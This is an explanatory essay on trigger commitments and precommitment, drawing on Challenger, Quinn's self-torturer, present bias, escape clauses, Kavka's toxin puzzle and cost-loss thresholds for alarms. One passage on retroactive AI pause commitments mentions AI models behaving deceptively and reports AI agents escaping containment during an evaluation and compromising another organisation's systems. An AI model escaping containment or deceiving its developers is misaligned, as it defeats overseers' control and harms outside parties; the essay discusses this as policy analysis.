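On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C). Managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36 °F (2 °C). The threshold resembled a trigger, but nobody had committed to it in advance, so the engineers had to defend it with limited data and a launch due in the morning.

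Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in a similar way. Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable one. They recommend requiring new evidence of safety for every generation of models. Their argument draws on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. All of these ended badly, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can't establish how often drift ends in failure. Some organisations that relax a standard are presumably right to do so.

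People can follow every rule and still gradually accept more risk, so a trigger commitment, as one more rule, may not help much. NASA already had a formal four-level review, and it approved the flights. A trigger would have done better only if it had been tied to the original design standard and reviewers had been unable to revise it from flight to flight.

There is some laboratory evidence that people tolerate gradual wrongdoing, but the best-known study needs to be treated with caution. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, describes four experiments in which participants had to catch others cheating. Participants were less likely to criticise cheating that got worse slowly than cheating that got worse all at once. In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after investigating allegations of falsified data in four other papers. She denies the allegations.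 Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in her joint papers came from, has a page on the 2009 experiments.

David Welsh and colleagues provide separate support, though they studied the people doing the cheating. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes their four experiments, in which people found small misdeeds easier to justify and so went on to commit larger ones. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill* reports that people who suddenly faced a large temptation were less likely to give in, and recommends that firms define misconduct clearly.

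### The self-torturer

Someone with a perfect memory and an unchanging standard can still go wrong by considering one step at a time. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each step up is so small that he can't feel the difference. Every week he can either stay where he is or be paid $10,000 to move up one setting, but he can never move back down.

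Each offer looks good because he gets $10,000 for a change he can't detect. But the changes add up, and at 1,000 he is in such pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0. He still remembers being free of pain, and he was never mistaken about how the next step would feel.

In Quinn's solution, the man decides at the outset to stop at a setting that earns him a good deal of money for bearable pain, and then stops there. This is a trigger commitment with the dial as its indicator. It works only if he keeps to the plan when one more step still looks attractive. The temptation to go on is an example of what economists call time inconsistency.

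Having a stopping point matters much more than which exact number he chooses. A natural objection is that any exact number is arbitrary, since if he chooses 150, he could have another $10,000 at 151 and feel no worse. But the same argument applies at 151 and at every setting after it, so a man who accepts it each time will end up at 1,000. Stopping at 140 when he could have stopped at 160 costs him $200,000, while never stopping leaves him worse off than if he had never started. Similarly, legislators can't show that a voting age of 18 is better than one of 18 years and a week, but they can give good reasons for not choosing 8 or 40, and for having a single age that everyone knows.

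Another reply is that some of the steps must be bad bargains. The man himself judges that the whole climb harms him by more than $10 million, so the thousand steps harm him by more than $10,000 each on average. Defenders of the puzzle can answer that pain may not add up like money, since a change that nobody can feel may not be a harm at all. They would then have to explain how a thousand harmless steps produce agony.

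The man can also make his choice less arbitrary by comparing each setting with 0, where he began, rather than with last week's setting. He might decide to stop at the first setting he can tell apart from 0 in nine blind trials out of ten. Someone could still ask why he chose nine and not eight, but his threshold is now clearly connected to what he wants to avoid.

An opponent may also exploit the puzzle by escalating in small steps, because no single step seems worth a fight.

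### Yes-or-no data

A threshold turns a quantity into a yes-or-no question, which can make slow change easier to see. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which participants were told about an invented town with cold winters and a lake. About half of the 766 participants saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made sure that the trends were equally strong.

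On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. The result was similar with records from five real lakes, which the researchers had chosen for their strong trends (7.8 against 6.7). These differences are moderate. In the first experiment, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake graph would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the temperatures roughly six times out of ten.

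A further experiment suggests why. Liu and colleagues generated all the data with a steady trend, then asked people whether it contained a sudden change. Of those who saw a lake graph, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who believed they had seen a sudden change also gave higher ratings for the effect of climate change. A statistical model used to find the most likely break in the data made the same mistake. Under the model, a slight rise in temperature could be ordinary variation between years, but a run of winters without ice looked more like a shift to new conditions.

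People may also care more about losing a frozen lake than about a number on a thermometer. To test this, the researchers relabelled the same yes-or-no data as winters above or below 29 °F. The wording made a difference when the trend was unclear, but not when it was obvious.

Liu and colleagues end by suggesting that, instead of warning the frog about gradual warming, "we should define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions". Their experiments support only part of this advice. Participants looked at eighty years of data in a session of about two minutes and then rated what they saw. They didn't have to act, and they hadn't lived through the change. Liu and colleagues don't know whether people would get used to a lake that no longer freezes.

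Noticing a change may not alter people's wider beliefs either. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analysed survey answers from 1,605 people about the weather in 2022. Those who had experienced more record-breaking days thought the daytime heat had been worse, even after the researchers allowed for the actual weather, but they were not detectably more likely to believe in climate change. Whether beliefs change matters less for a trigger commitment, because the people who made it have already chosen their response.

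A yes-or-no indicator can also mislead by making a gradual change look sudden, as it did in the lake graphs. The family in Victoria, whose trigger is a fire index of 50, may come to think that a day at 49 is safe, though it is almost identical to a day at 50. Liu and colleagues recommend showing people both kinds of graph where possible. Anyone who runs a trigger could similarly publish both the measurement and whether it has reached the threshold.

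### Promises that nobody made in 2020

Sometimes a danger has been growing for years before anyone thinks of setting a threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short proposal from 2025, suggests that people then ask what they would have promised a few years earlier and act as though they had promised it, which replaces today's baseline with an older one.

The proposal imagines somebody in 2020 promising to pause AI development if an AI did any of the following:

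- behaved in a way that looked deceptive or misaligned (at odds with what its developers intended)
- broke out of containment, even in a toy example
- showed some degree of agency, meaning an ability to pursue goals through its own actions.

According to the proposal, AI models had done or nearly done all of these by 2025, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place. The proposal accepts that people could dispute whether a model has reached one of these milestones, but argues that a model only has to look potentially dangerous to justify a pause. The containment milestone is now less open to dispute. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another organisation's live systems.

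One reply is that the earlier lines may have been badly drawn. "Some degree of agency" would cover many ordinary products that people now use without disaster. In 2020 people knew much less about how capable AI would work, and they may have picked some milestones because they seemed remote, without much reason to think them dangerous. Hindsight is also a problem, because the proposal's list for 2020 dates from 2025, when its author already knew what AI could do. Somebody else could invent a list that AI has not yet met. Statements written in 2020 would be better evidence.

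However, NASA and Thiokol also repeatedly decided that their earlier line had been too strict. The reason people changed their minds helps distinguish learning from drift. Tests of how much damage an O-ring can survive would be a good reason to move a line, but the safe return of the last flight is a poor one, because a ring could be close to failing on a flight that goes well. By this standard, the line about agency was probably too broad, since many systems with some agency have proved manageable. The lines about deception and escape are harder to dismiss, because nobody has found that such behaviour is harmless in more capable systems.

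A retroactive promise also lacks some advantages of a real one. Nobody made it in public before the danger grew, so a person who calls for a pause today can't point to an agreement and may still look fearful. But making one can show how far a group's baseline has moved, and anyone who wants to abandon an old line has to give a reason.

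## What makes a commitment hold once acting is costly

Quinn's man with the dial can choose a stopping point on the first day, but when he reaches it he still has to turn down another $10,000. The family in Victoria will have a similar problem on the first Extreme night of summer, when the children are asleep and there is no fire in sight. *Precommitment* means restricting one's own later choices, or making some of them less attractive, because one expects to choose badly later. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

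### Why people abandon their own plans

The economist Alfred Marshall noticed that poor people often bought coal and alcohol in small amounts, although buying more at once would have been cheaper, because they didn't want a stock in the house. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *“Eyes Open” Self-Control*, credits Robert Strotz with the first theory of why people need to restrict themselves in such ways. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) found that people who make the best possible plan generally won't follow it if they are free to reconsider, even when everything turns out as they expected. This is because people give less weight to things further away in time, and the distance shrinks as the date approaches.

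Suppose that carrying out a response costs 60 now and brings a benefit of 100 in the next period. The person gives everything later than the present half its full weight, a pattern that economists call present bias. One period ahead, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so acting is worth

0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20

and the person plans to act. When the moment comes, the cost has its full weight but the benefit is still a period away:

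0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10

The person now prefers to do nothing, although neither the cost nor the benefit has changed. An immediate penalty above 10 for backing out restores the plan, because doing nothing is then worse than acting. If the penalty came a period later, it would also count for half, so it would have to be above 20.

Impatience alone doesn't produce this reversal. Suppose instead that every period of delay halves the weight of costs and benefits again. One period ahead, the cost counts for 30 and the benefit for 25, so acting is worth −5. At the moment of choice, it is worth −10. This person never plans to act and so has no plan to abandon. Strotz proved that people can rely on following their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate, as this person does.

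He thought that people who foresee their own reversals can sensibly either precommit or choose the best plan they will actually follow. In the example, a smaller response that costs 20 and brings 50 is worth 15 in advance, less than the larger response's 20. But it is still worth 5 at the moment of choice, so the person will carry it out without any penalty. Someone who can't arrange a penalty may therefore do better to commit to a smaller response.

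A change of preference is not always a problem. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) compares two hotel guests who know they will want to watch a late film. One makes sure the room has a television, while the other tries to frustrate the later preference by asking for a room without a television, and might pay extra to have one disconnected.

Plans can also fail when nobody's preferences change. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a government that wants a flood plain to stay empty. If people knew that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would not live there. But once houses exist, protecting them is the best policy, and people who foresee this build there. The government therefore ends up with houses on the flood plain even though it makes the best available decision at each point. Kydland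 and Prescott stress that this can happen without officials being stupid or short-sighted.

Some economists recommend that governments follow rules. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can require the same policy in all circumstances, such as never providing flood relief, or set different responses in advance for different circumstances. Trigger commitments are rules of the second type, and other people's expectations can undermine them. Suppose a regulator promises to close a factory if pollution in the river reaches a stated level. The owner will install filters if he believes the promise, but not if he expects the regulator to relent. His doubt makes the promise harder to keep, because without filters the pollution reaches the threshold and the regulator must choose between the promise and several hundred jobs.

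### Gaining by giving up options

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, had earlier explained how people can gain by limiting their own choices. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows this valuation, so he has no reason to give in. The buyer then makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

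One weakness of the bet is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Anyone designing a trigger commitment should likewise expect that, when the response falls due, the people it would burden will look for whoever can release them from it.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses, who had himself tied up, the standard example of self-binding. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he says that people bind themselves to guard against passion, changing preferences and time inconsistency. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or avoid learning that it exists. Elster had once treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself. In *Ulysses Unbound*, he says it is closer to the truth, though too strong, to say that people in politics only try to bind others, as Ulysses did when he put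 wax in his rowers' ears.

Outsiders have reason to ask who will bear the burden of a commitment. A company that proposes a trigger for its whole industry may expect its rivals to reach the threshold first. Such a rule can still be worth having, but the company's enthusiasm for it is poor evidence that the company will comply when it reaches the threshold itself.

### Comparing the means of binding

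Physical restraint is the most reliable way to prevent an action. Schelling's examples range from putting the alarm clock across the room to taking a drug that makes alcohol nauseating. But while ropes can stop Ulysses from steering towards the Sirens, restraint can't make someone drive their family to town. It therefore suits responses that involve stopping something, such as a machine shutting itself down when it overheats.

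Schelling points out that the law doesn't enforce promises people make to themselves, so an American can't authorise a health resort to hold them against their later wishes. Someone who wants discipline can join the army, however, because the army has its own interest in keeping its recruits. A legal commitment usually needs a second party like this, with a reason to insist on it.

Putting money at stake directly changes the calculation in the worked case. Ariely and Wertenbroch, in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), describe an earlier experiment by Trope and Fishbach in which people could set their own penalties for failing to undergo small, unpleasant medical procedures. They chose higher penalties for the more unpleasant ones. But few people may want a penalty at all. In the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account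 whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% signed up. Smokers offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those not offered it.

In a study by Ariely and Wertenbroch, 51 professionals on a course at MIT chose their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. They could have chosen the last day of the course for all three without penalty, but most set earlier dates. A parallel class of 48, whose teacher spaced the deadlines evenly, earned an average grade of about 89, compared with 86 for those who chose their own. In a second study, 60 students proofread three texts for pay. Those with evenly spaced deadlines did best, those who set their own came second, and those with a single final deadline did worst. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate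 but only partly solve the problem when they choose their own deadlines.

Later studies have not supported the second result. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading study and found that changing the deadlines made a negligible difference to performance. *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower* (Burger, Charness and Lynham, 2010) had already found that regular deadlines on a long task neither reduced procrastination nor helped people finish. The first MIT study compared two existing classes, which may have differed in other ways. So there is good evidence that some people want to bind themselves, but only weak evidence that deadlines help them.

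Delegation gives the decision to someone who doesn't face the same temptation. Schelling (1956) describes using an agent who has either instructions that are hard to change or separate incentives. An insurance company, for instance, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it needs a reputation for future cases. Many governments leave interest rates to an independent central bank for a similar reason. The family in Victoria has delegated the measurement to the authorities but kept the decision to leave. If the grandmother drove out to collect the children whenever the rating reached Extreme, the family would be delegating part of the response too.

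Reputation is often the only thing a government or company can put at stake. In an experiment published in 2007 by the political scientist Michael Tomz, over 1,000 American adults read about a country invading its neighbour. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher when the president threatened to send troops and then did nothing than when the president stayed out of the conflict. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later found that part of this penalty came from people who disliked the threat itself, so people probably dislike inconsistency less than the 16 points suggest.

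A trigger commitment is often closer to an assurance than to a threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that leaders' fear of public punishment can make assurances credible as well as threats. But the paper argues that reputation is probably too weak to convince rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country benefits. Such experiments also ask about imaginary leaders, while real voters judge a leader on many other things.

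Simple if-then plans carry no penalty for failing to act. Psychologists call plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y" *implementation intentions*. Choosing the situation in advance makes it easier to notice and the response more automatic. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests in 2006 and found that these plans had an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on whether people achieved their goals. This means a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than one without a plan about two times out of three. A 2024 update with 642 tests found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome.

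The gains can be much smaller outside the laboratory. Katherine Milkman and colleagues sent employees of an American company reminders about free flu vaccinations. About 33% of those who received an ordinary reminder got vaccinated, compared with 37% of those whose reminder also prompted them to write down a date and time. A plan like this mainly helps people who want to act but forget or never get started. In the worked case, the person remembers but still puts the value of acting at −10. When the response requires a large sacrifice, an if-then plan needs to be combined with something else that binds the person to act.

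### Telling news from temptation

The main objection to precommitment is that people learn things after they make a rule, and following it blindly means ignoring what they have learned. Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open.

His account also suggests how to separate new information from temptation. In his problem, people abandon the plan even though everything has happened as they expected. If the authorities lower tomorrow's rating from Extreme to High, the family has learned something new about the danger. But the parents already knew in spring that the children would be asleep and the sofa bed uncomfortable, and they chose the rule anyway. They can therefore ask whether they would have written an exception for tonight's circumstances if they had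 thought of them at the time.

People tempted to break a commitment often find arguments for doing so. Somebody who wants to stay at home will look up the wind speed, notice that it is falling, and sincerely regard this as new information. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer, Ulysses settles this in advance by telling them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. But if he had seen a rock ahead and shouted a warning, the rowers could not have heard it through the wax in their ears, and they would have taken his shouting as proof that the Sirens had got to him.

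Schelling raises a deeper doubt about whether the earlier self should prevail. He recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors ignore Captain Ahab's pleas and hold him down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Schelling first thought this an easy case, but later decided that he couldn't tell whether saving a life was worth an hour of extreme pain, and that he had just taken sides. He also notes that he writes about getting up in the morning only when he is awake. Precommitment is easier to defend when other people would bear the harm. The couple's children can't weigh a comfortable night against a fire, and they have an interest in the rule, so neither parent should be able to waive it on a whim.

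### Escape clauses

An *escape clause* is a stated condition under which someone may set a commitment aside. In economists' models, a policymaker typically follows a rule in normal times and may depart from it after a large shock, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty discourages use of the clause for small inconveniences. Some AI companies' frameworks also contain escape clauses.

The worked case shows how large that penalty should be. Suppose the benefit is still 100 in the next period, but the cost of acting isn't known until the day. Judged in advance, acting is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 100. On the day, the benefit counts for only 50, so without a penalty the person acts only if the cost is below 50. With an immediate penalty of 50 for backing out, the person acts whenever the cost is below 100, which matches the advance judgment.

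| Cost of acting | Worthwhile when judged in advance? | No penalty | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | Backs out | Acts | Acts |
| 90 | Yes | Backs out | Acts | Acts |
| 150 | No | Backs out | Backs out and pays 50 | Acts at a loss |

A moderate penalty therefore works as an escape clause, while a very large one forces people to act when they shouldn't. A fixed penalty works less well when the news is about the benefit. Suppose the danger turns out to be smaller, and acting brings only 50 at a cost of 60. The response is no longer worthwhile, but the person still acts. On the day, they value that benefit at only 25, so acting is worth 25 − 60 = −35, which is still better than paying the penalty of 50. To handle this, the rule needs a condition that somebody can check, such as whether the authorities have withdrawn the rating.

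Escape clauses also affect what other people expect. The economist Maurice Obstfeld analysed governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but may devalue in an emergency. If investors and workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest rates and wages. These make the fixed rate harder to maintain, so the clause can help cause the emergency it was meant for, and the government may devalue when it otherwise would not have.

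Schelling (1956) advised people who make threats to leave as little room for judgement as possible, because visible loopholes weaken a threat. If the limit is vague, both sides will have an interest in deciding that it hasn't been reached. He accepted that a precise rule may have to be partly arbitrary. His advice also applies to escape clauses. "Unless the authorities lower the rating before 8 p.m." excuses far less than "unless circumstances change", which could cover almost anything.

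He also doubted that one large response should be tied to a single critical level. Recipients may not believe a donor who threatens to cut off all aid, but a donor who reduces it slightly after each misuse of funds can show early on that the threat is real. A trigger commitment can follow the same pattern, with several thresholds and a modest response at each. Present bias still affects every step, but the early steps require little, and people who take them build a record of keeping their commitments that they would lose by skipping a later step.

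### Keeping a plan after its purpose has passed

Sometimes the benefit of a commitment arrives before you have to carry it out. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and the money will arrive in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You are free to change your mind once you have the money.

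By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. You therefore have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. But if you can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to drink, and without the intention you get nothing. Kavka concludes that people can't intend something just because intending it would benefit them, as they can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them. Their intentions depend on their reasons for the act itself. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) later tried to calculate the best course of action and arrived at one he himself considers irrational.

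The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended a different view, which McClennen called *resolute choice*. A resolute person adopts a plan and then treats it as a reason to act, without judging each step afresh. In one of Gauthier's versions, you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a day of illness and a million dollars is better than neither, so you should drink the toxin. But if you threaten a mutually ruinous war and the threat fails, fighting would leave you worse off than if you had made no threat, so you should not fight.

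Critics reply that by the time of drinking, a life without the plan is no longer available, so the comparison with it is irrelevant. This seems right if the only question is what the person can still bring about. But resolute people would collect more money from such billionaires, and Kavka allows that someone who took pride in never breaking a promise to themselves could succeed. The dispute is partly about whether to assess single actions or the kind of person who performs them.

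Few trigger commitments match Kavka's toxin puzzle exactly, because acting usually still brings some benefit, as when leaving an area at risk of fire protects the family on the day. But part of the benefit often comes before anyone has to act. In the smoky room, the steady members of the group helped create an agreement that spared timid people embarrassment, and they may see no danger themselves when the alarm rings. Walking out still protects the others' reputations and makes the next agreement believable. The factory owner's position is closer to Kavka's if the regulator grants a permit in return for a promise to close later, because once the owner has the permit, closing brings only losses. A careful regulator would not rely on the owner's resolve. Kavka's puzzle rules out outside incentives, such as a contract to give away one's fortune if one doesn't drink, but a real regulator can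 demand a deposit.

### When the party that made the rule can rewrite it

Schelling (1982) explains that a promise to oneself has no legal force because the person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. An organisation that can amend its own policy at any time is in much the same position.

In the worked case, the penalty for backing out has to be more than 10. Suppose the penalty for breaking the rule is 15, but the penalty for rewriting it first is 4. The person will rewrite the rule and avoid the penalty of 15. The effective penalty is the smaller of the two, so even a strict rule is a weak commitment if its author can easily change it.

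One remedy is to delay changes to the commitment. Kydland and Prescott suggest that economic policy rules should be simple, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and hard to change except in emergencies. Congress could pass such rules with a two-year delay before they take effect. In the worked case, if a change takes effect only in the next period, the person can't use it to escape today's cost and can only decide about the next occasion. Seen from a period away, acting is again worth 20, so they leave the rule alone. They can still respond to new information. If they have learned that acting will cost 150, it is worth 0.5 × (100 − 150) = −25, and they change the rule.

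A delay helps less when the temptation lasts. A company that is losing customers to a rival this month will probably still be losing them next year. Patell and Guest describe two further problems for governments that promise restraint. Leaders and their aims change, so a successor may not share the intentions of whoever made the promise. The gains from breaking the promise may also grow until a penalty that once seemed large looks trivial. They discuss having governments place assets in escrow and forfeit them if they break their word, but doubt that the sums could easily be made large enough.

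A commitment is stronger if someone else can refuse changes to it. Elster's chapter on constitutions quotes Spinoza on the Persian kings, who were worshipped as gods but could not repeal established laws. It is hard to explain what stops a king from repealing them anyway. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses, and why a popular president would obey constitutional limits that conflict with immediate interests. The same question applies to a board or regulator if the organisation can replace its members.

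If nobody can block a change to a rule, publishing the change at least lets outsiders compare the old rule with the new one and ask for an explanation. The rule then holds only as far as its author fears losing reputation, and a plausible explanation can protect that reputation. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in survey experiments published in 2012 that Americans judged a president who backed down from a threat less harshly if the president cited new information. That is reasonable when the information is real, but an author who gives in to the temptation to rewrite a rule will usually cite new information too, so somebody else needs to be able to check it.

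## How to choose the indicator and the threshold

A family that keeps to a badly chosen trigger may do worse than a family without one. If the threshold is too low, they will spend much of the summer at the grandmother's house, and if it is too high, they will still be at home when the fire arrives. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses, so the right level depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

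### Weighing false alarms against misses

Suppose that acting costs *C* and averts a loss of *L*, and that the danger has a probability *p* of occurring. Acting costs *C* whether or not the danger comes. Doing nothing costs *L* if it comes and nothing otherwise, which averages out at *p* × *L*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C*/*L*

If acting costs 2 and the loss is 100, acting is worthwhile once the probability of the loss exceeds 2%. At exactly 2%, 50 firings of the trigger cost 100 in total and avert one loss of 100 on average, so the trigger breaks even although 49 of the 50 firings are false alarms.

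Weather forecasters have long used this rule to advise users of their forecasts. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of someone whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss, and who should therefore act when the forecast probability exceeds 10%. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* concludes more generally that the best threshold for each user is their own ratio of cost to loss, so two people with the same forecast can be right to act differently.

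After a season, anyone can check how a threshold performed. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives a formula that counts a cost of *C* for every hit or false alarm and *L* for every miss. Suppose that *C* is 2, *L* is 100 and four dangers occur in 100 days. A low threshold catches all four but also gives 46 false alarms, so its total cost is 50 × 2 = 100. A higher threshold catches three, misses one and gives seven false alarms, so its total cost is 10 × 2 + 100 = 120. The low threshold is better, even though 92% of its alarms are false, compared with 70% for the higher one.

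The rule also explains some disagreements that look like disputes about the facts. A company deciding when to halt a dangerous project bears the whole cost of halting, but much of the harm from an accident might fall on others. If the company would bear only 10 of the 100 units of harm, its ratio is 2/10, and it will prefer to wait until the probability reaches 20%. Its managers and its neighbours could therefore agree on the danger and still want thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

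*Predictability and economic value* (Richardson) accepts that the cost-loss model has obvious limitations. The worst one for new dangers is that nobody knows the probability of harm. If a catastrophe would cost a million times as much as preventing it, the model implies acting at a probability of one in a million, and no one can estimate a probability that finely. The model is still useful in reverse, because someone who proposes a threshold can work out the probability at which it would be correct and ask whether anyone believes the danger is that unlikely.

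### Whether false alarms wear people out

The calculation assumes that people keep responding after false alarms. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers run up the hill two or three times for nothing and stay at home when the wolf comes. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* treats the story as a cost-loss problem and suggests that the boy may have overestimated how rational the villagers were. If one cry in four is genuine, the villagers should keep coming as long as losing the flock would be more than four times as bad for them as making the run.

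On average, 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). A warned household's chance of being hit is much lower than 25%, because a tornado can touch down inside the warned area and still miss the house.

Researchers long found little evidence that these false alarms did any harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* then compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, using casualty records that begin in 1986. It found strong statistical evidence that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the recent local rate was higher, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The newspaper also quotes James Spann, a television forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, who had no doubt that false alarms killed people there in 2011. Almost 80% of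 warnings in Birmingham were false.

Casualties are indirect evidence, because they don't show who took shelter. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked people directly how they responded to warnings. A county's actual false-alarm rate predicted residents' responses, but not what they believed the rate to be. People also disagreed widely about what counts as a false alarm. It is hard to see how residents could react to a rate they don't know, unless they develop a vague distrust of warnings without keeping count. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect responses. The evidence suggests some false-alarm fatigue, at least for tornadoes, but doesn't establish how large the effect is.

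Its size strongly affects the choice of threshold. Suppose a town sees 50 weak signs of danger a year, each with a 3% chance of being real, and two strong signs, each with a 50% chance. As before, acting costs 2 and averts a loss of 100. People who ignore a warning lose nothing unless the danger comes.

| When the alarm sounds | Share who respond | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signs only | 90% | about 164 |
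| All signs, no fatigue | 90% | about 119 |
| All signs, with fatigue | 50% | 177 |

Each weak sign is worth acting on by itself, since 3% is more than 2%. But if sounding the alarm for every weak sign makes people ignore the strong ones too, the town is better off staying silent about the weak ones.

Reducing false alarms also has drawbacks. A 2017 Christian Science Monitor article describes American forecasters who were missing more tornadoes and giving shorter notice as they reduced false alarms, and raises the possibility that this trade-off was saving lives.

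People who have made a trigger commitment may react to false alarms differently from the public. Because they have promised to respond, they are more likely to propose a higher threshold than to ignore an alarm. It helps if they write down at the start how many false alarms they expect. A family in Tasmania that expects about ten nights away each year has no new reason to change its rule when the seventh turns out to be a false alarm.

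### Leaving enough time

A response has to start early enough to finish before the danger arrives. If the indicator rises by the same amount each month, the threshold can be found by subtracting the rise expected during the response from the dangerous level. Many quantities, such as infections early in an epidemic, instead double at regular intervals, and the threshold then has to be much lower than most people would guess.

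Let *D* be the level at which the danger lies, *k* the number of months the indicator takes to double, and *m* the number of months the response takes. The indicator will double *m*/*k* times while people are responding, so they need to start at

threshold = *D* ÷ 2^(*m*/*k*)

Suppose the dangerous level is *D* = 64, the indicator doubles every *k* = 4 months, and the response takes *m* = 12 months. The indicator then doubles three times during the response, so the threshold is 64 ÷ 8 = 8. Anyone who calls for action at that point will seem to be overreacting, because the indicator is only at an eighth of the dangerous level and half of the total rise will come in the last four months.

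The formula is fragile if growth speeds up.

| Doubling time | Lead time from a threshold of 8 | Threshold that leaves 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 16 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 4 |
| 2 months | 6 months | 1 |

If the doubling time falls from four months to three, a group that starts at 8 will finish three months too late. Suppose the group puts the chance of this at 20% and would suffer the whole loss of 100 if it finished late. Starting at 4 would then be worth up to 20 in extra costs.

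Mistakes about the danger level do less harm. If the danger lies at 32 instead of 64, the group loses one doubling time, or four months, however long the response takes. Infrequent measurement also reduces the time available to respond. A group that measures every four months may learn of a crossing almost four months late, so its response effectively takes up to 16 months, and the threshold should be 4. Monthly readings would usually be cheaper than acting that early.

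### Qualities of a good indicator

The threshold formula works only if the indicator rises before the harm does. Other people should also be able to check the indicator, and it should be hard to dispute or manipulate. The official fire danger rating does well on all counts. It comes out days ahead, anyone can look it up, and it depends on the weather, so a parent who would rather stay at home can't manipulate it. Few indicators are as good, because improving one of these qualities often makes another worse.

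Early signs are usually the easiest to dispute. The clearest evidence that a country has built a nuclear weapon is a nuclear test, but by then it is too late to prevent it. Hymans and Gratias compare two red lines for Iran's nuclear programme. President Barack Obama drew the line at having a nuclear weapon, and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew it at having the capability to build one. Netanyahu's line leaves more time to respond, but according to Hymans and Gratias, it depends on the assumption that having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb is essentially the same as having the bomb. Anyone who rejects that assumption will see a response at that point as a false alarm.

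An indicator can be easy to count and still be a poor measure of the danger. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that during the Cold War a preference for tangible indicators drew attention to how many weapons each side had and away from what the Soviet Union wanted to do with them. He thinks the same preference misled the countries trying to stop an Iranian bomb. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile, but how dangerous it is depends on the government's intentions.

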